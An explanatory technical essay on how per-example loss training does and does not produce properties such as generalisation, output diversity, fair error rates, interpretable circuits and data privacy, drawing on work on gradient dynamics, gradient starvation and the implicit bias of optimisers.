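# Whether training on a per-example loss can instil properties the loss does not express

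## Per-example losses and the properties they leave out

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. In the standard method, a computer runs the network on examples with known answers, scores the error on each one, and changes the weights slightly so that the average error falls. It repeats this many thousands of times. The method is designed to lower only this average.

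People usually want more from a network than a low average error on a fixed collection of examples. They may want it to learn a general rule, give varied answers, make mistakes equally often for different groups of people, have an internal structure that someone can read, or hold certain goals. The average error measures none of these properties. Researchers in learning theory, fairness, interpretability (the study of what networks compute internally) and AI safety disagree about how far training produces them anyway, and about how much extra loss terms or changes to the training procedure can help when it does not.

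### The loss and how training lowers it

Write $w$ for the full list of weights and $f_w$ for the function that the network computes with them. A *model* is a network together with one setting of its weights. A *training example* is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$: an input, and the output that the trainer wants for it. The *per-example loss* $\ell$ compares the model's output on that one input with that one target and returns a number, larger for worse errors. With $n$ examples, training tries to minimise

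$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

*Theory of Deep Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Arora, Arora and colleagues, compares this training loss with the *expected loss*, the average loss over everything the data source could produce. Nobody has all of those examples to compute the expected loss, so researchers use the training loss instead.

For a language model, a network that predicts text, $x_i$ is a stretch of text and $y_i$ is the next word (in practice a token, which may be only part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to $y_i$. The loss is 0 when $p$ is 1, about 0.69 when $p$ is one half, and about 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred.

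The *gradient* $\nabla L(w)$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

Textbooks call minus the gradient the direction of *steepest descent*: the change of weights that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given size. That is correct if "size" means ordinary straight-line length. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, treat the general case, in which one first picks a *norm*, a way of measuring how big a change is, and then finds the change $\Delta w$ that minimises

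$$g^\top \Delta w + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta w\|^2.$$

The first part, with $g$ for the gradient, is the predicted change in the loss. The rest penalizes the size of the step. Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient is $(3, 1)$. If step size is measured by straight-line length, the best step moves the first weight three times as far as the second. If it is measured by the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one weight, the best step moves both weights equally far, and its direction depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries.

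The *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Examples include SGD, Shampoo and Adam, which is very widely used. Both Adam and Shampoo accumulate information from past gradients. Bernstein and Newhouse show that without this accumulation, Adam becomes steepest descent in the maximum norm, and Shampoo becomes steepest descent in the spectral norm, which measures a matrix by the most it can stretch a vector. Adam matches steepest descent only in direction, because the plain sign rule it reduces to omits the factor by which exact steepest descent would scale the step (*Clarifying Shampoo*, 2026). Choosing an optimiser therefore also means choosing how to measure the size of a weight change, and $L(w)$ does not determine that choice.

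A *regulariser* is a term $R(w)$ that the trainer adds to the loss, giving $L(w) + \lambda R(w)$. A common one is the sum of the squared weights, which penalises large weights. A regulariser can depend directly on the weights, unlike $\ell$, which takes only outputs and targets.

A *held-out test set* consists of examples that come from the same source as the training examples but are not used in training, so the loss on them estimates the expected loss. A model that had only stored its training examples would do badly on it. According to Arora and colleagues, large language models are often trained on so much text that each piece is used only once or a few times, and the test loss ends up almost equal to the training loss. This is evidence that the model will do about as well on new text of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of text.

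A *minimiser* is a setting of the weights that makes the training loss as low as possible, and large networks have many. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline "underspecified" if it could return many different predictors with similar risk. Those predictors can behave quite differently on data from a new source.

### Four kinds of property outside the formula

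The loss $L(w)$ only compares the model's output on each of $n$ inputs with that input's target. It leaves out the model's outputs on other inputs, the relations among its outputs, how it computes them, and how the weights came about. The properties people want can be sorted the same way.

A model has *generality* if it is right on inputs of a task that the training examples do not cover, because it computes the rule. Suppose a network learns addition from sums of three-digit numbers. A minimiser that adds numbers of any length correctly has the same value of $L(w)$ as one that fails at four digits. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that this gap follows by definition, because the training loss comes from data of one kind and so leaves performance on out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data) unspecified. A feature that predicted the answer well in training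 may be irrelevant or misleading elsewhere, and a model that relies on it will then fail.

Diversity is a *set-level property*, meaning that it belongs to a set of outputs rather than to any single output. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 (80.5%) compared time to a river. A river is a good answer to the request, so any problem lies in how often the models gave it.

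Researchers disagree about how bad the problem is in general. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported heavy repetition within and between models. They drew 50 answers from one model to one open-ended question, and in 79% of cases the average similarity of the answers exceeded 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because answers to the same question exceed 0.8 in 20% to 32% of pairs even when they express different ideas. This is a good objection, but it does not explain the whole effect, because same-question pairs in the original study exceed 0.8 roughly two to three times as often. Neither team collected human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds the pattern across 23 models and 13 languages. It describes the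 causes as unclear, with candidates ranging from the optimiser to the training data, so the repetition is not in itself evidence against per-example losses.

Differences in error rates between groups are also set-level properties. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that when the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested a facial recognition algorithm that police use to search a national database, it found false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The disparity, more than a hundredfold between the lowest and highest rates, exists only across many cases, since a single false match is just an error. The ICO, the country's data protection regulator, acknowledged "historical bias in the algorithm" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).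 The Home Office replied that it had procured a replacement with no statistically significant bias, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. If so, the gap is not inherent in the task. The figures measure only the finished system's outputs, so they don't establish what in its development caused the gap.

Other properties concern a network's internals, such as sparsity (few connections in use) and modularity (separate parts doing separate jobs). Two networks with the same outputs on the training inputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but after each optimiser step they set all except the largest weights in every matrix to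 zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit (a set of internal parts and connections) that could still do the task. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of comparable loss. One of them, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for being understandable, and they spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow them.

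A network's goals, if it has any, are also internal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that nobody knows how to train chosen inner properties into a system, as opposed to outward behaviour that a loss can score.

Privacy of the training data is a property of the training procedure. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the book's first few words are enough to extract nearly all of it. Probing the finished model can reveal a leak like this, but it can't guarantee that there are no others. Differential privacy, the strict form of such a guarantee, bounds how much any single example can influence the trained model. The bound compares training with the example to training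 without it, so it can't be verified from one set of finished weights.

### Three claims that often run together

The sections below separately test the claims that the loss does not reward a property, that training does not produce it, and that training cannot be made to produce it. These claims are easy to confuse, but none implies the next. Trained networks can have a property that the loss does not reward, and changing the training can produce a property that was missing before.

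A loss can reward a property that does not appear in its formula. Cross-entropy, for example, has no term for pronouns, but it can still reward a model for resolving them. Arora and colleagues discuss a classic example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers have no doubt that "they" means the councilmen. A model that divides its probability evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on the question of who feared violence, while a reader's loss would be zero. A model that cannot resolve pronouns will make avoidable errors of this sort throughout a corpus, so lowering the loss favours learning to resolve them. The loss does not reward differences between models that never show in their outputs on the $n$ training inputs.

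We also can't predict what training will produce from the loss alone. Storing the training text word for word lowers the training loss, so the loss favours memorisation, if anything. Yet Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. Some of the books may have been rare in a given model's training text, or absent from it, and the result falls well short of a privacy guarantee.

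The hardest claim to establish is that no training method can produce a property, since a failed attempt rules out only the method tried. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied networks that were accurate on average but poor on particular groups. The obvious remedy is to minimise the average loss on the worst-off group instead of the average loss over all examples. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a related method for when the groups are unlabelled, which minimises the average loss over a chosen fraction of the examples, those with the highest loss.

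For large networks, the worst-group objective failed when Sagawa and Hashimoto used it alone. Losses of this kind cannot be negative, so if their average over all examples is close to zero, the average within each sizeable group must be close to zero too. The networks already fitted the disadvantaged group's training examples perfectly, but made errors on new members of that group. The objective worked when combined with either a stronger than usual penalty on large weights or early stopping. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. The modified training came much closer to equal accuracy, which the average loss had not rewarded and standard training had not produced, but writing that property into the loss was not enough by itself.

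Whether training instils diversity also depends on which of a model's answers one examines. Jiang and colleagues argue that the remedy should include changes to training, because users should not have to work to get varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the less common metaphors already appear under the default prompt, and that different prompting reliably raises measured diversity without retraining. A model's default answers can be monotonous even though it can produce alternatives, and in that case training has failed to produce diversity only in the defaults.

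Modified training can succeed but leave the model less useful or require much more computation. Google's VaultGemma Team (2025) trained the language model described in *VaultGemma* with differential privacy from the start. They detected no memorisation in it, whereas every non-private model in the same family showed some, but it was only about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Weight-sparse training needs substantially more computation than ordinary training, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and nobody has yet found a reliable way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

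## What each training step responds to

Take a network that outputs a single number, and treat its output at each possible input as a separate quantity. The training loss contains only $n$ of these quantities, one for each training input. If $x$ is any other input, $f_w(x)$ does not appear in $L$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_w(x)} = 0.$$

When a network learns addition from three-digit sums, the loss does not directly reward right answers or penalise wrong ones on any four-digit sum.

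Training changes them anyway, because the network computes all its answers with the same weights. A gradient step on the training examples moves the weights, and the output at $x$ moves with them. For a small step the change is

$$\Delta f_w(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x, x_i)\,\ell'_i, \qquad K(x, x_i) = \nabla_w f_w(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_w(x_i),$$

where $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output there. The function $K$ is a *kernel*, a measure of how strongly two inputs are coupled. It is large when the same weight changes raise both outputs, and zero when the outputs have no weights in common. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived this description of training and gave the kernel its name.

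The loss supplies only the error terms $\ell'_i$. The kernel depends on the architecture and the current weights, and other optimisers combine the gradients differently. A lookup table with a separate weight for every input has a kernel of zero between different inputs, so it can fit the training set perfectly without changing any other answer. A linear model $f_w(x) = w\cdot x$ has the kernel $x \cdot x_i$. Training it on the input $(1,0)$ changes the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ by the same amount and does not change the output at $(0,1)$.

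Jacot and colleagues proved that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, its kernel stops changing during training. In that limit, the architecture and the scale of the initial weights determine in advance how training on one example will affect the network's outputs on other inputs. The kernel of a finite network changes as the network learns, so the training data can also influence which inputs affect each other.

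In a language model, the loss at one position in a text also affects what the model learns to compute at other positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin et al., 2026) separates the gradient behind an internal feature into three parts. The first comes from the error on the next word, the second from errors on later words, since later predictions can use what the model computed earlier, and the third from the use of the same weights at every position. A feature can therefore develop where it does not help predict the next word. The paper uses this decomposition to trace the origins of syntactic features in a small language model and of the internal board representation in OthelloGPT, a network that predicts moves in the game Othello.

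### The gradient fades as the network fits its examples

With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the right answer has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. This size is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so an example that the model already predicts well adds almost nothing to the average gradient. If a network has fitted all its examples by memorizing them, very little gradient remains to move it toward the rule behind them. Some small networks still find the rule much later, an effect called grokking.

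The gradient for one feature can fade in the same way as the network learns another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this. Suppose every example of a class contains feature A, and only some also contain feature B. The network learns A quickly and becomes confident on all the examples, including those with B. Their gradients shrink, so the network gets too little gradient to learn B properly.

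In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, penalties on large weights, a switch to Adam and changes of architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

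Their formal definition concerns the end of training. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the trained model's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making one feature stronger leaves the model responding less to the other. They prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the network behaves as in the fixed-kernel limit, there are two classes, and the data couple the two features in a particular way. The proof does not cover ordinary finite networks, where the evidence is experimental. Replacing the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs did restore the curved boundary: it held down the response to the dominant feature, which allowed the response to the other one to grow.

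### What one step does for new examples

None of this explains why networks usually do well on new examples from the same source, but the gradient of a single training step partly does.

Each possible example has its own gradient at the current weights. Let $m$ be the mean of these gradients over the whole data source and $C$ their covariance matrix. The trace $\operatorname{tr} C$ is the total variance of the gradient across examples. A training step changes the weights by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the average gradient of $n$ examples and $\eta$ is a small step size. To first order, the loss on those examples falls by $\eta\, g\cdot g$, and the loss on a new sample with average gradient $g'$ falls by $\eta\, g\cdot g'$.

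Now average over possible samples. The new sample is independent of the training sample, so $g\cdot g'$ averages to $|m|^2$. But $g\cdot g$ multiplies the training sample's gradient by itself, chance fluctuations included, and averages to $|m|^2 + \operatorname{tr} C/n$. This gives

$$\text{expected fall in training loss} = \eta\left(|m|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr} C}{n}\right), \qquad \text{expected fall in loss on new data} = \eta\,|m|^2.$$

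Roberts (2021) derived this result in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* without assuming anything about the architecture. Suppose $|m|^2 = 1$ and $\operatorname{tr} C = 50$. With 10 examples, a step lowers the training loss by $6\eta$ and the loss on new data by $\eta$, so five sixths of the reduction in training loss is specific to the sample. With 1,000 examples, the reductions are $1.05\eta$ and $\eta$, so nearly all of the reduction carries over to new data. The training loss is computed only from the training examples, yet in expectation a small step also lowers the loss on new examples whenever $m$ is not zero.

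The derivation needs weights that do not depend on the training sample, which is true at the first step. If a network then keeps reusing its examples, its weights adapt to them, and the gradients on training data and new data no longer have the same distribution. *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"*, a commentary on the paper, says the argument fails once training reuses data. Roberts notes that the two distributions diverge quickly as a model overfits, which adds a further term to the gap. If every batch is new, however, the formula applies at every step, with $n$ as the batch size. Large language models are often close to this case because their training repeats little text.

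Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, tested an equivalent formula for the ratio of the two falls, which is 1/6 and about 0.95 in the examples above. They trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 images and up to half of the labels randomised. Early in training, the measured ratios were close to the predicted ones. Later they scattered more widely, as expected once the weights depend on the sample, but the correlation between measured and predicted ratios stayed high even after 2,500 passes through the data. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the ratio to scale each weight's update separately.

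### Shared and private features

Under the formula, progress carries over when the mean gradient is large compared with the variation between examples. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) explains how this can lead a network to a general solution when it could have memorised instead. The paper illustrates this with a linear model and four training examples, though the effect is easier to see with 100.

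Suppose 100 training examples share one feature, and each also has a private feature that no other example has. Each example's target is 1 or −1, and both of its features equal the target. Training starts with all weights at zero and uses half the squared error as its loss. At the first step, each example's gradient has size 1 on the shared weight and size 1 on its own private weight. All 100 examples push the shared weight in the same direction, so the average gradient there has size 1. Only one example pushes each private weight, so the average there has size 0.01.

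Throughout training, the shared weight gets a hundred times as much gradient as each private weight, so gradient descent ends with about 0.99 on the shared weight and 0.0099 on each private one. On a new example, whose private feature was not in the training data, this model outputs 0.99 of the target. A model with 1 on every private weight and 0 on the shared weight would fit the training data just as well but would output 0 on the new example.

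The one-step formula leads to the same conclusion. If the supply of private features is unlimited, $|m|^2 = 1$ and $\operatorname{tr} C = 1$ here, so the first step lowers the training loss by $1.01\eta$ and the loss on new data by $\eta$. Without the shared feature, the training loss would fall by only $0.01\eta$ and the loss on new data would not fall. The network could still memorise, but much more slowly.

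Chatterjee and Zielinski connect this to *stability*, meaning that the trained model changes little if one training example is swapped for another. Removing an example hardly affects the average gradient on the shared weight, because 99 others still push it the same way, but it removes all the gradient on that example's private weight. Learning theorists have long known that stable procedures do about as well on new data as on training data. The paper proves a bound on the difference in performance that tightens as gradients agree more, but they call it extremely loose and useful only qualitatively.

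Depth can strengthen the preference for shared features. If each weight is a product of two factors, the gradient on each factor is proportional to the other, so weights that have already grown grow faster. In a four-example model with this change, the shared feature outgrew the other features exponentially, and the gap between training and test loss became negligible.

### How the account has fared in experiments

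To measure agreement in real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski divide the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients, then multiply by the number of examples. The result is roughly the number of examples that each example helps at that step, including itself. It is 1 when all the gradients are at right angles to one another, and 50.5 in the 100-example model above.

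Researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs and on images of pure noise. It fitted both training sets almost perfectly. In a sample of 50,000 photographs, their measure of agreement between examples' gradients peaked at about 40 and stayed around 20 while the loss was falling. On noise, it usually stayed below 5. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference with a related measure on a smaller image dataset, where agreement stayed low throughout training if the labels were random.

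AlexNet, an older image classifier, was an exception. Its measure also reached 40 on noise, although it reached more than twice that on photographs. On noise, Chatterjee and Zielinski found almost no agreement in AlexNet's first layer but plenty in the later ones. They suggest that the first layer memorised the examples and the later layers then treated them all alike. This is plausible, and they built a toy network that behaves this way, but it means high agreement over a whole network is not reliable evidence of a general solution.

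Their interventions are better evidence than their measurements, because an intervention changes the proposed cause and tests for the effect. For each weight, they used the median of three batch averages instead of the mean, which discards a push that appears in only one batch. They compared the two methods on ImageNet with none, half or all of the training images replaced by noise.

| Training images | Gap between training and test accuracy, mean | Same gap, median |
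|---|---|---|
| All real | 47.15 points | 43.34 points |
| Half noise | 77.13 points | 25.90 points |

When half the images were noise, the median method learned the real images but not the noise. When all the images were noise, it learned nothing, while the mean method memorised them all. These networks therefore seem to memorise noise through weakly supported gradient directions. But on real photographs, the median method removed less than four points of a 47-point gap. It may not have fully suppressed those directions, because each of its averages already covered 256 images, or much of the gap may have another cause.

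The account also predicts which examples a network learns first. Chatterjee and Zielinski collected ImageNet examples that ResNet-50 reliably learned early and others it learned late. The early ones had more similar gradients. But when a network trained on each example alone, early and late examples took about the same number of steps to learn. This suggests that an example is easy because of what it shares with the rest of the training set.

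All of these experiments used images. For language models, *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* (Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposes that shared gradients lead to shared solutions, which generalise because they are shared. It reports that this hypothesis can explain when circuits emerge during training. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) describes "zero-sum learning", in which the gradients of different examples become systematically opposed, so that improvements on some examples cancel improvements on others. The paper proposes this as the reason the loss starts to fall more slowly. Because opposed gradients cancel, the average gradient can be small even when the network has not fitted its examples.

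### Hidden rules and shared shortcuts

A rule can be true of every example and still have almost no effect on the gradient. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows this for *parities*. The input is a string of $d$ zeros and ones, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each of the $2^d$ possible subsets gives a different rule. The paper proves that, at any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across these rules is at most $G^2/2^d$, where $G$ bounds how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. With $d = 30$ there are over a billion rules, and the gradient is nearly the same whichever one is true.

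The network in the experiment was large enough to represent every parity, but at around $d = 30$ it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. More data would not help, because the theorem concerns the gradient averaged over all possible inputs. A rule that uses only some of the relevant bits predicts the parity no better than chance, so no small change of weights leads toward the answer.

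Extra labels can supply the missing gradient. In another experiment, each input was a set of pictures of sloping lines, and the answer was the parity of their slopes. Trained on the final answer alone, the network succeeded with one or two pictures but failed with three, even after 20,000 iterations. With an additional loss on the slope in each picture, it found a good solution within 2,500 iterations.

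Shortcuts cause the opposite problem, because they produce plenty of gradient. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer throughout the training data but isn't part of the true rule. Pezeshki and colleagues compare networks that rely on shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was responding to its trainer's unconscious signals. If all the training examples share a shortcut, their gradients all reinforce it, just as they all reinforce the rule.

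If the shared feature in the 100-example model is the true rule, and we add a shortcut that agrees with it on every training example, both weights end at about 0.5. On a new example where the shortcut disagrees with the rule, the two contributions cancel and the output is 0. If the shortcut feature is twice as large as the rule feature, the output is about −0.6 times the target, so the model gets the answer wrong.

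By the one-step formula, the expected fall in loss on data from a different source with mean gradient $m'$ is $\eta\, m\cdot m'$, which can be negative. With the larger shortcut, it is $-3\eta$ on examples where the shortcut is reversed, so even the first step raises the expected loss on them.

This objection does not undermine the shared-gradient account as an explanation of good test scores, because a shortcut that works throughout the data source also works on the test set. Pezeshki and colleagues make a related point about starvation: if training and test data have the same dominant feature, ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting. But the objection does show that shared gradients are not enough to infer generality, because agreement between gradients cannot distinguish a rule from a shortcut that matches it on every example. Chatterjee and Zielinski leave open whether their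 theory could explain why image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape.

Exceptions in the training data can separate the rule from the shortcut. If the features are again equal in size and the shortcut is reversed in 5 of the 100 examples, training fits the other 95 first and their gradients fade. The gradients from the five exceptions persist, raising the rule's weight and lowering the shortcut's. By the end, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.04, so the output on a new example with a reversed shortcut is 0.91 of the target.

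That result depends on the model being slow to fit the exceptions through private features. If those features are ten times as large, the model mostly stores the five exceptions individually, and its output on the new example drops to 0.09. The large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* look more like this second case, since they fit the disadvantaged group's training examples but were not accurate on new examples from that group.

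## Which of the equally good solutions training reaches

Even a model with two weights can have infinitely many minimisers. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and let the only training example be the input $(1, 2)$ with target 5. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ gives zero loss. These pairs form a line, and training ends at one point on it. The tendency of an algorithm to reach some minimisers rather than others is its *implicit bias*.

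### Three norms, three solutions

Both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is $-r\,(1, 2)$, where $r = 5 - w_1 - 2w_2$ is the remaining error, so its direction never changes.

Steepest descent in the Euclidean norm (straight-line length) therefore moves the second weight twice as far as the first. In the maximum norm, steepest descent is called sign descent and moves both weights equally far. In the sum norm, which adds up the absolute changes, it changes only the weight with the largest gradient, here the second. In each case the weights move in a straight line until they reach zero loss.

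| Norm | Final weights | Prediction for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Maximum | (5/3, 5/3) | 5/3 |
| Sum | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

Each end point is the minimiser closest to the start under its own norm. Which one generalises depends on the true rule. The Euclidean solution is right everywhere if the rule is $y = x_1 + 2x_2$, while the sum-norm solution is right everywhere if only the second input matters.

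With more training examples, gradient descent from zero still finds the linear regression minimiser with the smallest Euclidean length, because every step is a weighted sum of the training inputs. It is not guaranteed to find the minimiser that is smallest in either of the other two norms.

The starting point matters too. From $(3, 0)$, gradient descent ends at $(3.4, 0.8)$ and predicts 3.4 for the input $(1, 0)$.

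The way the model builds its weights also affects which solution training reaches. Suppose each weight is the product of two factors, and every factor starts at 0.1. The model can still compute exactly the same functions, but this construction again favours weights that have already grown. Gradient descent with small steps ends at about $(0.16, 2.42)$, close to the sum-norm solution, even though its steps are still Euclidean.

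Even the step size can affect which solution training reaches. *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (Nakkiran, 2020) constructs a regression with two weights in which each input involves only one of them, chosen at random. With three training examples, there is a 3/4 probability that one weight gets two examples and the other gets one. In that case, if $a$ is the error in the weight with two examples and $b$ is the error in the other, the training loss is $\frac{2}{3}a^2 + \frac{1}{3}b^2$, while the expected loss is $\frac{1}{2}a^2 + \frac{1}{2}b^2$.

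Very small steps reduce $a$ twice as fast as $b$, so when the training loss reaches a small value $\varepsilon$, nearly all the remaining error is in $b$ and the expected loss is about $1.5\varepsilon$. A step size of 1.5 flips the sign of $a$ each time without shrinking it, and removes $b$ in one step. If small steps then bring the training loss down to the same $\varepsilon$, the remaining error is in $a$ and the expected loss is $0.75\varepsilon$. The expected losses differ only because training stops early, since this problem has only one minimiser and both schedules would eventually reach it.

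### Maximum margins

The best-developed theorems about implicit bias concern classification. Let each label $y_i$ be 1 or −1, and let the loss on an example be $\log(1+e^{-z_i})$, where $z_i = y_i\, w\cdot x_i$ is positive if the model classifies the example correctly. The data are *separable* if some weights $w$ make every $z_i$ positive. In that case no finite $w$ minimises the loss, because doubling such a $w$ doubles every $z_i$ and lowers the loss. The weights grow without limit, and the theorems describe the direction they grow in.

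The *margin* of $w$ in a given norm is

$$\gamma(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i\, w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|}.$$

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a linear model with separable data converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin if the step size is constant and small enough. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest $z_i$ come to dominate the gradient, so the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest training points. Gunasekar and colleagues extended the result that year to steepest descent in other norms, which maximises the margin in the norm used to measure its steps.

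When we train a classifier on the input $(1, 2)$ with the label 1, the three norms again lead to the directions $(1, 2)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. Only $(1, 1)$, the direction from sign descent, assigns the label 1 to the input $(3, -2)$.

Gradient descent converges slowly to the limiting direction. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) cites a rate of $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, if it takes a thousand steps to get within some distance of the limiting direction, it takes about a million to halve that distance. A model trained for a practical number of steps may therefore be some way from the solution in the theorem.

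A maximum margin does not imply generality either. If the true rule uses only the first input and the second is a shortcut, all three directions misclassify $(1, -2)$, although each has the largest possible margin in its own norm.

The results for neural networks are weaker and mostly cover *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. Lyu and Li showed that any direction to which the weights converge under gradient descent satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a maximum, because the problem is no longer convex.

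Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved similar results for more popular optimisers. Adam tends toward maximising the margin relative to the maximum norm of the weights, while Muon, a newer optimiser for training large language models, tends toward maximising it relative to the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. The proofs apply to smooth networks on two-class problems, with training modelled as a continuous flow with a decaying learning rate. They also require the direction of the weights to converge to one with a positive margin.

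### When small details change the limit

Muon shows how fragile these results can be. In its ideal form, the optimiser factors each gradient matrix as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ and uses $UV^\top$ as the step, which keeps the matrix's directions but gives them equal strength. This step is steepest descent in the spectral norm, and Fan and colleagues proved that the method maximises the spectral margin in linear classification.

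The exact factorisation takes a lot of computation, so the practical version divides $G$ by its Euclidean length plus a small constant $\varepsilon$, then applies a polynomial five times to approximate $UV^\top$. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this version converges to the ordinary Euclidean maximum margin on separable linear problems, as gradient descent does, if the step size is constant and suitably small. Late in training, $G$ becomes much smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the division is almost the same as dividing by a constant. The polynomial is nearly linear for such small inputs, so the step becomes approximately a multiple of the plain gradient.

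Their simplest test has one training example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The Euclidean solution has diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while the spectral solution has equal weights. With the weights swapped, these correspond to $(1, 2)$ and $(5/3, 5/3)$ in the two-weight example. When $\varepsilon$ is zero and the usual polynomial is applied five times, the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger lies between 5/9 and 3/4, so training reaches neither solution. Training recovers the spectral margin with a different polynomial that is applied more times as training goes on.

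Wu and colleagues leave open whether neural networks behave this way late in training. The default $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-7}$, so gradients have to become extremely small before $\varepsilon$ dominates, and ordinary training may stop well before that.

Adam has a similar constant, which prevents division by zero. Earlier work that included it found that Adam tends toward the Euclidean maximum margin, because the constant eventually dominates the denominator. Gronich and Vardi leave it out because they consider it usually negligible in practice. Batch size also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean maximum margin when it uses one example per step, but the maximum-norm margin when it uses all the examples at once. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, reaches the maximum-norm margin at every batch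 size.

### Is implicit bias a hidden regulariser?

In the regression example, adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ puts the minimiser at about $(0.98, 1.96)$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the minimiser approaches $(1, 2)$. Gradient descent without a penalty ends at the same point, so it acts as if the trainer had added a very weak regulariser.

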